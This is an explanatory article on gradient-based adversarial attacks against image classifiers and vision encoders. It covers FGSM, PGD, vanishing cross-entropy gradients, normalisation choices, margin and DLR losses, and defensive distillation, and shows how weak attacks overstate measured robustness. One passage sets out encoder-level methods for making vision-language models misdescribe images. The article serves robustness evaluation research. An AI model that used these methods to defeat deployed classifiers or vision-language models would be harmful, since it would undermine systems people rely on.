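# Gradient normalisation, momentum and step size in adversarial attacks, and their effect on measured robustness

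## Threat models, attacks and measured robustness

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to a model's input that makes the model fail. For an image classifier, the change is usually faint noise that leaves the picture looking the same to a person but makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers measure robustness by running an attack on every picture in a test set and reporting the share that the classifier still labels correctly.

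Measured robustness depends on the classifier, on how large a change the attack may make, and on how good the attack's search is. Most attacks search by following gradients, so their success depends on numerical choices: how to rescale the gradient at each step (normalisation), whether to carry earlier gradients forward (momentum), and how far to move each time (step size). A bad choice makes the attack fail more often, and the result doesn't show whether the attack was weak or the model is robust.

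### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

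The cross-entropy loss J(x, y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class y. In the example, it is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel's value increases. The attack then changes the pixels to increase the loss.

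### The attack as constrained optimisation

Without a limit, the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a budget ε on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. A norm measures this size. For example, δ = (3, −4, 0) raises the first pixel of a three-pixel image by 3, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

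- The L1 norm adds up the absolute entries: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry: 4.

So with ε = 4, this change is within the L-infinity budget but exceeds the other two. The L-infinity norm limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change, so (4, 4, 4) has the same L-infinity norm as (3, −4, 0). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such norm budgets highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They still defend using these budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

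An untargeted attack, one that any wrong label satisfies, is then the following problem, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write for the L-infinity norm:

maximise J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack minimises J(x + δ, t) under the same limit, where t is a wrong class chosen in advance. An untargeted attack moves the image away from the correct class, towards no particular wrong one. On ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes, the resulting mistake may be uninteresting, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) give this example in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, where they targeted the least likely class to get more interesting mistakes.

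Trying each wrong class in turn as a target can beat a single untargeted run, as Carlini and colleagues note, even though the untargeted problem is easier because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) both ways, with 40 steps each. Accuracy fell to 93.2% under the untargeted attack and to 92.7% under the targeted one. The difference is only half a point on one model, but it is in the opposite direction to what theory alone would suggest.

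Part of the problem is that the loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is misclassification. Suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives the true class probability 0.3 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The cross-entropy loss is 1.20, but the label is still correct. If the model instead gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, it misclassifies the input even though the loss is only 0.71.

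### One step and many steps

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is the best possible move if the loss is linear in the input. For logistic regression, this gives the exact worst case. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of attacked digits at ε = 0.25, with pixels running from 0 to 1. A deep network is only approximately linear, and only near the original input, so a single long step can overshoot or go in an unhelpful direction.

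Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. With step size α, budget ε and T steps, the L-infinity version goes like this:

1. Draw each entry of δ₀ at random between −ε and ε, and set x₀ = x + δ₀, clipped to valid pixel values. This is the random start.
2. Compute the gradient gₜ = ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) at the current point, always with the true label y.
3. Take a step: z = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ).
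4. Project: move each pixel of z to the nearest value that is within ε of the original pixel and inside the valid range. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Return to line 2 until T steps are done, then check whether the classifier gives the final image a wrong label.

The projection returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest value within it. Suppose a pixel started at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Its allowed range is 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and a step increases it to 109, the projection moves it back to 108. A pixel that started at 3 can range from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't be negative.

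Kurakin and colleagues had already published nearly the same procedure under the name "basic iterative method", but theirs starts at the original image instead of a random point. With a random start, the attack is worth repeating on an image it failed to break, because the second run follows a different path. A researcher can restart twenty times and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

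### True and measured robust accuracy

For a given model, set of test images and set of allowed perturbations, the true robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The measured robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly when a particular attack chooses the perturbations from that set. Measured robust accuracy can never be lower than true robust accuracy, because an image that is classified correctly under every allowed perturbation is also classified correctly under the one the attack chooses.

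An image counts towards true robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. The attack returns one of these perturbations, so every such image also counts towards measured robust accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy.

An adversarial example inside the allowed set proves that the model fails on that image, and anyone can check this by feeding the example to the model and looking at the label. An attack with a faulty projection that lets pixels change by ε + 1 leaves the allowed set, so it can make measured robustness lower than the true value.

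A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. With ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, each value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed images around one original can have up to 3,780 digits. A 20-step PGD run tests about 20 of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound, which may be useless if the attack is weak.

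Mądry and colleagues point to a case where testing with FGSM alone was misleading. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on pixels from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier gives all these squares the same label, which is correct for at most one class. The reported 70% must therefore be due to FGSM missing attacks that would have succeeded.

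They trained their own MNIST model on PGD examples to make it robust, but its measured robustness falls as the attack's search improves. Every row uses the same model and budget (ε = 0.3).

| White-box attack | Steps | Runs per image | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
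| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The gap can be much larger. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels all its attack results as upper bounds on robust accuracy. On one MNIST classifier, the bound from PGD was more than 22 percentage points higher than the bound from a different attack.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 images in a test set before any attack. At the same ε, one attack makes it misclassify 400 of them and another 550, so measured robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 45% under the second. These results are consistent because both are upper bounds on the classifier's true robust accuracy on those images at that ε. The lower bound is still zero. Researchers who ran only the weaker attack would report 60% in good faith.

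Combining the two results may lower measured robustness below 45%, but checking this requires a record of which images each attack broke. If the 400 images broken by one attack are all among the 550 broken by the other, the combined figure stays at 45%. If the two sets don't overlap, 950 images are broken and the figure falls to 5%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for success rates per example, and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), counts an image as broken when at least one of the four succeeds. Even then, the result is an upper bound on robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high AutoAttack score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two.

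### What the threat model fixes and what the optimiser fixes

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defence claims to be secure. For the attacks above, these are the allowed set (the norm, ε and the valid pixel range), the attacker's knowledge of the model, and what counts as success. The optimiser is the search procedure used within those conditions: the loss it maximises, the update rule, the step size, the starting point and the stopping rule.

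Most items belong to the threat model if changing them could change the true robust accuracy, and to the attack if it could not. A larger ε can lower the true robust accuracy, and so can accepting any wrong label instead of one chosen label. A new loss function or a smaller step size cannot change it, because the model and the allowed images stay the same. If two reported accuracies conflict and only the optimiser differs, the lower number replaces the higher one. If the threat model differs, the numbers measure different things, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't break the defence, even if the attack is instructive.

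The attacker's knowledge is part of the threat model because it determines which searches the attacker can run, although it doesn't change which perturbations fool the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model and its gradients. In the transfer setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model, and it may or may not fool the real one.

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of white-box PGD at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy that had never trained on adversarial examples.

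Which optimiser produces the stronger attack can depend on the target model and the attacker's access to it, so comparisons need to state both. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested them on the related Inception v4. Single-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Repeating the sign step many times raised the rate on Inception v3 to 100% but lowered it on Inception v4 to 22.8%.

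A limit on the number of steps is hard to interpret. If a team claims that its model withstands "attackers who take at most 20 gradient steps", the limit could be an assumption about the attacker or only the point at which the team stopped its test.

A threat model can reasonably include a limit on the attacker's computation, because real attackers have finite computing power. Cryptography sets such a limit by considering only adversaries who run in polynomial time. Mądry and colleagues cite this precedent for their "first-order adversary", an attacker who uses only gradients. Scionis and colleagues likewise fix a query budget, the total number of forward and backward passes through the model, before comparing attacks.

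Carlini and colleagues reject limiting the number of iterations in white-box attacks, because few reasonable threat models let an attacker compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly argues that if two models are otherwise equally robust, one is no more robust because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The objection seems right, and the cryptographic precedent gives less support than it appears to. A polynomial bound excludes attacks whose computation grows faster than any polynomial in the key length, but it doesn't distinguish 20 steps from 200. Mądry and colleagues propose restricting the kind of information the attacker uses, and they freely raised the number of steps and restarts in their own tests. Scionis and colleagues find that larger query budgets tighten the estimate, so the budget behaves like a stopping rule.

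A cap on gradient steps alone also doesn't rule out any perturbation, because an attack's random start can land on an adversarial example before the attack takes a step. For the claim to mean anything weaker than full robustness, the team would have to fix the update rule and starting point as well, and it would then be describing a single attack.

The cap belongs to the threat model when someone other than the attacker can enforce it. A company that offers a classifier over the internet can cut off a customer after 1,000 queries. This is a serious obstacle, because Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without access to the model's internals may well need more than 100,000. A white-box attacker runs a private copy of the model, so no one else can enforce a cap.

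Step counts in white-box experiments are therefore best read as stopping rules, and researchers often choose them for convenience. Kurakin and colleagues say they chose theirs by rule of thumb, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds more often. The 40-step attack on the MNIST model above would probably have failed this check, since going to 100 steps lowered the model's accuracy by another 1.4 points.

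## Why untargeted attacks can stall on small gradients

Extra steps help an attack only if each one moves the image a useful distance. An unnormalised gradient step equals the step size times the gradient, so it is short wherever the gradient is small. When an untargeted attack uses the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is usually smallest at the start, while the classifier is still confident in the correct label. The attack can then use all its steps without moving far from the original image, and the researcher counts that image as robust.

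### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

Let zᵢ be the logit of class i, pᵢ its softmax probability and y the true class. The loss is

J = −log p_y = −z_y + log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)).

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The first term contributes −1, for the true class only. So

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every wrong class, and ∂J/∂z_y = p_y − 1.

As a vector, the gradient is p minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, it is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09).

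By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓJ = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y).

Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. These weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient is at most 1 − p_y times as long as the longest vector ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y). At p_y = 0.9999, that factor is 0.0001.

Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten raises its confidence without changing any predicted label. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, and 1 − p_y falls from 0.33 to 0.000045. The gradients of the logits also become ten times longer, but this offsets very little of the fall in 1 − p_y.

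For a targeted attack, which minimises −log pₜ, the same derivation gives a logit gradient of pₜ − 1 for the target class t and pᵢ for every other class i. At the start, pₜ is near 0 and p_y is near 1, so the entries for the target class and the true class y are about −1 and +1, close to their maximum size. The attack therefore raises the target logit and lowers the true-class logit. The gradient vanishes only as pₜ approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) treats this late vanishing as a problem for transfer attacks, which can gain from increasing the target logit's margin over the others even after they fool the substitute model.

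Some other targeted losses start with tiny gradients. Carlini and Wagner tried 0.5 − pₜ, and every entry of its gradient contains pₜ as a factor. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, attacks using this loss succeeded on 55% to 71% of images, depending on how they kept pixels in the valid range, while attacks using cross-entropy succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of both losses to a gradient that averages 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The derivation above and their success rates support this explanation for 0.5 − pₜ but not for targeted cross-entropy.

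### A linear example with a margin of 10

For a classifier with two classes, let the margin m be the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. Suppose m = w·x + b, where x is the image and the weight vector w has length 1. Moving the image a distance d directly against w lowers the margin by d, so an image with m = 10 is 10 units from the decision boundary.

The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient has length 1 − p_y = 1/(1 + exp(m)). At m = 10 this is 0.0000454. With a step size of 1, each raw step lowers the margin by that length, and the number of steps to the boundary is approximately

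∫₀¹⁰ (1 + exp(m)) dm = 9 + exp(10) ≈ 22,000.

The first unit of distance takes about 13,900 of these updates, and the last five together take about 150. After 100 updates, the margin has fallen by less than 0.005. With an L2 budget of 12, an adversarial example would exist, but a 100-step test would still record the image as robust.

Dividing the gradient by its own length makes every step 1 unit long, so the attack reaches the boundary in 10.

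Raising the step size is a poor substitute. α has to be about 22,027 for the first raw step to cover one unit. The second step is then 2.7 units long and the third is 41, because the gradient grows quickly as the margin shrinks. A raw step at the boundary would be 11,000 units long.

| Loss and update | Step size α | Length of first step | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, raw gradient | 1 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |
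| Untargeted, gradient scaled to length 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Untargeted, raw gradient | 22,027 | 1 | 3 (the last is 41 units long) |
| Targeted, raw gradient | 1 | 0.99995 | 11 |

With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks move in the same direction, so the difference between 11 updates and 22,000 comes entirely from the length of the gradient.

Overshooting does no harm in a linear model, since every point beyond the boundary is misclassified. In a deep network, however, projection would bring a step of 41 units back to the edge of the budget, where the gradient computed at the starting point may be useless.

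The sign step in the standard L-infinity version of PGD also discards the gradient's length, so it doesn't stall in this way.

### Losses that measure distance between features

Some attacks don't use class labels. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and writes text, first runs the image through a vision encoder f that turns it into a list of numbers called features. An untargeted attack can try to push these features as far as possible from those of the clean image by maximising

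D(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

The problem is worse with this loss, because the gradient at the clean image is exactly zero. D is 0 at δ = 0 and can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum. An attack that starts there never moves, and normalisation can't help because a zero vector has no direction.

Close to the clean image, f(x + δ) − f(x) is approximately Aδ, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The gradient is then about 2AᵀAδ, so starting a thousand times closer to the clean image makes it a thousand times smaller. Each raw step multiplies δ by I + 2αAᵀA, where I is the identity matrix and α is the step size. The perturbation therefore grows exponentially, fastest in the direction to which the features are most sensitive. At 1% growth per step, it takes about 1,090 steps to get from 0.000001 to 0.05.

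*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) trains models to give stable outputs, and its loss, a divergence between the clean and perturbed output probabilities, has this zero gradient. The method uses power iteration, starting from a random direction and rescaling the result to unit length after each gradient computation. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a single iteration was enough for high performance on several benchmarks. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) points out that cosine distance also has a zero gradient at the clean input.

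A recent attack on vision-language models starts very close to this zero. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, add Gaussian noise of scale 0.000001 to an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, then run 50 steps on the vision encoder alone. Their pseudocode uses raw gradient steps, but in the text they call the method iterative FGSM, which would mean sign steps. They don't give the step size.

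With sign steps, the tiny initial perturbation would hardly matter, since the first update would move every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full α. With raw steps, the perturbation has to grow 50,000-fold to fill a budget of ε = 0.05, or about 24% per step on average. Whether it grows that fast depends on the missing step size and the encoder's sensitivity.

Zini and colleagues report untargeted success rates between 93.0% and 99.8% on four models at ε = 0.05. They used a second language model to judge whether the descriptions of the clean and altered images differed in meaning. These rates show that the attack did not stall on most images. But they didn't compare starting points or update rules, so it's unclear whether the tiny start prevented any successes, or which update rule produced the results.

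The targeted version starts at the unaltered image and needs no noise, because the features of the source image already differ from those of the target image. It succeeded only 2% to 41% of the time at the same budget, probably because it is harder to make the model describe a randomly chosen and usually unrelated image.

The tiny starting noise also has an effect only if the number format is precise enough. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a pixel in that range changes nothing. In 32-bit numbers the spacing is about 0.00000006, so the noise does change the pixel.

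The choice of distance also matters after the first step. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with 100 PGD steps of 1/255. At ε = 4/255, the model's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 39.6 when the attack maximised Euclidean distance and to 7.1 when it minimised cosine similarity. Both losses have zero gradient at the clean image, so the zero gradient can't explain the gap. Mei and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few feature dimensions that the rest of the model hardly uses.

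### Small, zero and misleading gradients

In the margin-10 example, the gradient is small but points the right way, so normalisation fixes the problem completely. Normalisation doesn't help when the computer has rounded the gradient to zero, or when the gradient points in an unhelpful direction.

A number rounds to zero when it is too small for its format. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is roughly 2⁻¹²⁷, and a wrong class's probability gets that small at a margin of about 88. Every entry of the gradient may then be exactly zero, which stalls sign steps too, because the sign of zero is zero.

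*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows this stalling on a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, only reduced accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, even though it used sign steps. With a loss based on logit differences, it reduced accuracy to 41.16%. In a separate test of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, made the same attack much more effective.

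Rounding can also distort a gradient's direction before the gradient reaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. A program that computes p_y − 1 by subtraction then gets 0 for the true class, while the rival's probability is still nonzero, at about 0.00000003. The computed gradient still raises the rival's logit but no longer lowers the true class's. If the attack normalises this gradient, it takes a full-length step in a partly wrong direction.

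*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this damage as a relative error. Its upper bound on that error is a fixed rounding error (2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers) divided by the main term of the gradient. That term is proportional to 1 − p_y, so the bound doubles each time 1 − p_y halves.

A gradient can be large and accurately computed and still lead the attack away from any adversarial example. This can happen when the gradient points towards a wrong class that the attack can't reach within the budget, or when the classifier's output jumps as the input changes. For one defence whose output jumps in this way, with 79.28% clean accuracy, *Reliable evaluation* found 39.99% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 20.44% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. With more queries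 and restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. Rescaling the gradient would not have revealed these failures, because its direction would still have been unhelpful.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradients rounding to zero is defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to reduce the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It uses a temperature T, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax:

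1. Train a first network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

During training, the second network can only produce confident predictions by making its logits about 100 times larger, to cancel the division. The logits are still that large at test time, when they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner measured an average L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits without distillation and 482 with it. With distillation, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient.

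Those attacks were targeted, and targeted cross-entropy should have a gradient near 1 at the start. The small gradients probably come from the order of the computation. A program that calculates pₜ first rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm.

Dividing the logits by T again before the softmax made an attack based on L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, work on distilled networks, as did replacing cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits. With the logit loss, Carlini and Wagner's own attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 size of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

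The division did not fix every attack. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. An older attack that chooses pixels one pair at a time also failed, even though it already used the logits and so had no vanishing gradient. It gives equal weight to changes in all logits, including those of classes the model is very unlikely to predict, and distillation magnifies those irrelevant changes.

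A milder case is the gradient masking that *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found in a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. The masking is hard to detect unless the attacker rescales the logits, and the attacker also has to search for a suitable scale.

### Margin losses and the difference-of-logits ratio

Instead of rescaling a small gradient, an attacker can choose a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink with confidence. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

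CW = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y.

The margin loss is zᵢ − z_y, where i is the wrong class with the largest logit. It is positive exactly when that logit exceeds the true class's. Its gradient, ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), does not contain the factor 1 − p_y. In the linear example, this gradient has length 1 everywhere, so 10 unnormalised gradient steps reach the boundary.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. A model that divides all its logits by a million keeps its labels but has margin gradients a million times smaller, and an extreme enough scale could make them round to zero. *Reliable evaluation* therefore proposes the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

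DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, the value is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 for 200, 100 and 0. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gets the same independence from scale in a different way. Its attack uses gradients of logit differences, and its result is provably the same when a positive constant multiplies every logit.

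*Reliable evaluation* ran Auto-PGD with three losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR have similar averages, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR looks like the safer default of the two.

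DLR has weaknesses too. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the linear example. It can also barely lower the true class when the second and third logits nearly tie. For logits of 10, 0.1 and 0, its derivatives are about −0.001, 0.1 and −0.099, so the first step mostly separates the second and third logits. Cross-entropy also did better than DLR on all nine tests of defences that add randomness to the classifier. An attack on such a model has to lower the model's confidence in the true class well past the point where the label first changes, because the label can vary from one run to the next.

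Yu and colleagues object that both losses discard some of the logits, which may weaken the attack. They keep cross-entropy and multiply the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits and t is a constant. The attack recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as fixed when computing the gradient. With two classes, differentiating through Δ as well would give a zero gradient, because the rescaled gap always equals t.

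An earlier version of the method set t = 1 by trial and error. Yu and colleagues instead derive a value of t that minimises their error bound. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR or the earlier version. In the linear example, the bound is lowest at t ≈ 1.28, so t = 1 was already close.

This rescaling protects the gradient from rounding but doesn't give it a fixed length. With t = 1, the gradient at a margin of 10 has length 0.027, about 600 times its length without rescaling. With a step size of 1, an attack using the rescaled gradient would reach the boundary in a little under 200 updates, compared with 10 if the gradient were normalised to unit length.

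## Gradient normalisation by largest entry, by sign and by other norms

Normalising the gradient fixes the length of each step, so an attack keeps moving where the gradient is tiny. Each method of normalising divides the movement among the pixels differently.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α the step size. Each of the four common updates adds one of these vectors to the current image:

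- **Raw:** α · g.
- **L2-normalised:** α · g / ‖g‖₂. The whole step has straight-line length α.
- **L-infinity-normalised:** α · g / ‖g‖∞. The pixel with the largest gradient entry moves by α, and the others move in proportion.
- **Sign:** α · sign(g). Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by α.

The raw, L2-normalised and L-infinity-normalised steps all point along the gradient and differ only in length. The sign step also changes the direction, because it discards the relative sizes of the entries.

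For a three-pixel image with gradient g = (0.004, −0.001, 0.0005), a step d raises the loss, to first order, by g·d, the sum of each pixel's movement times its gradient entry.

| Update | Step, in multiples of α | First-order rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | (0.004, −0.001, 0.0005) | 0.000017α |
| L2-normalised | (0.963, −0.241, 0.120) | 0.0042α |
| L-infinity-normalised | (1, −0.25, 0.125) | 0.0043α |
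| Sign | (1, −1, 1) | 0.0055α |

For one step on one image, dividing the gradient by a norm is the same as choosing a different α. If the gradient's largest entry is 0.004, a raw step with α = 250 is identical to an L-infinity-normalised step with α = 1. Normalisation matters because the gradient's size varies between steps and between images, so no single α suits them all. Code that attacks a batch of images therefore has to find the largest entry separately for each image. If it divides by the largest entry in the whole batch, the attack can still stall on images with small gradients.

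### Budget, penalty and normaliser

An "L-infinity attack" usually limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, but the same norm can also serve as a penalty. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) gives an alternative version in which the attacker minimises λ‖x′ − x‖ − J with no hard limit on the change, and λ sets how heavily larger changes are penalised.

A normaliser applies to each update, not to the total perturbation, so it can be used with any budget. For example, *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) divides each update by its L-infinity norm, and one version of the attack then enforces an L2 budget.

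Tao and colleagues and *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021), among others, also describe the sign function as a way to normalise the gradient. The description is reasonable because taking signs removes the gradient's scale. But in a paper about L-infinity budgets, a reader can easily take "normalised gradient" to mean division by the largest entry. The formulas distinguish the two operations, since L-infinity normalisation divides every entry by the same number, while the sign function divides each entry by its own magnitude.

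Tao and colleagues interpret the sign step as an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. In the example, these step sizes are 250α, 1,000α and 2,000α, so the pixel with the smallest gradient gets the largest step size. They also show that AdaGrad, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by the square root of its accumulated squared gradients, reduces to the sign step when it uses only the current gradient.

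### The best first-order step under each norm

Suppose no pixel may move by more than α in one step. The first-order rise in the loss is the sum of gᵢdᵢ over all pixels, so each term can be maximised separately. A term reaches its maximum, α|gᵢ|, when dᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ). The best step is therefore the sign step, and its first-order gain is α times the L1 norm of the gradient, or 0.0055α in the example.

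If the limit is on the step's L2 length instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g·d ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖d‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂,

with equality only when d points along the gradient and has length α. That is the L2-normalised step. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give it as the L2 form of the fast gradient sign method, with α equal to the whole budget. Under an L1 limit, the best step moves only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, for a gain of α‖g‖∞.

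L-infinity normalisation gives the longest step along the gradient that moves no pixel by more than α, but that step is not the best one under any of these three limits.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, use the same pairing of norms to analyse training on one-step attacks. Up to terms of order ε², such training adds ε‖g‖₁ to the loss for an L-infinity attack and ε‖g‖₂ for an L2 attack. They also ran seven untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. On every model, iterated sign steps were the most effective attack for perturbations measured in L-infinity, and L2 PGD was the most effective for those measured in L2. This agrees with the derivation, but the two attacks also project differently, so the result doesn't test the normaliser alone.

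Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, compute the best step under all three norms and pick one for each pixel. On three ImageNet models, accuracy under their attack was 1.9 to 7.6 points lower than under the L-infinity version of AutoAttack. However, their attack has a separate budget for each norm, so its perturbations can leave the L-infinity ball. The lower accuracy may come from this larger set of allowed perturbations rather than a better search.

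### Arguments for and against discarding magnitudes

The main argument for sign steps is that they reach the limits of an L-infinity budget in few updates. Suppose the loss is linear, with the example's gradient everywhere, and let ε = 8 and α = 2. The allowed perturbation that raises the loss most is (8, −8, 8), and sign steps reach it in 4 updates. After 4 updates, L-infinity-normalised steps have reached (8, −2, 1), which gives 78% of the largest possible rise in the loss. They need 32 updates to bring the last pixel to its limit, and raw steps need 8,000.

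Against this, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object that the sign step points away from the gradient. The angle θ between the two satisfies

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂),

where D is the number of entries and none of them is zero. In the example, θ is about 40 degrees. If the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 37 degrees, however large the image is.

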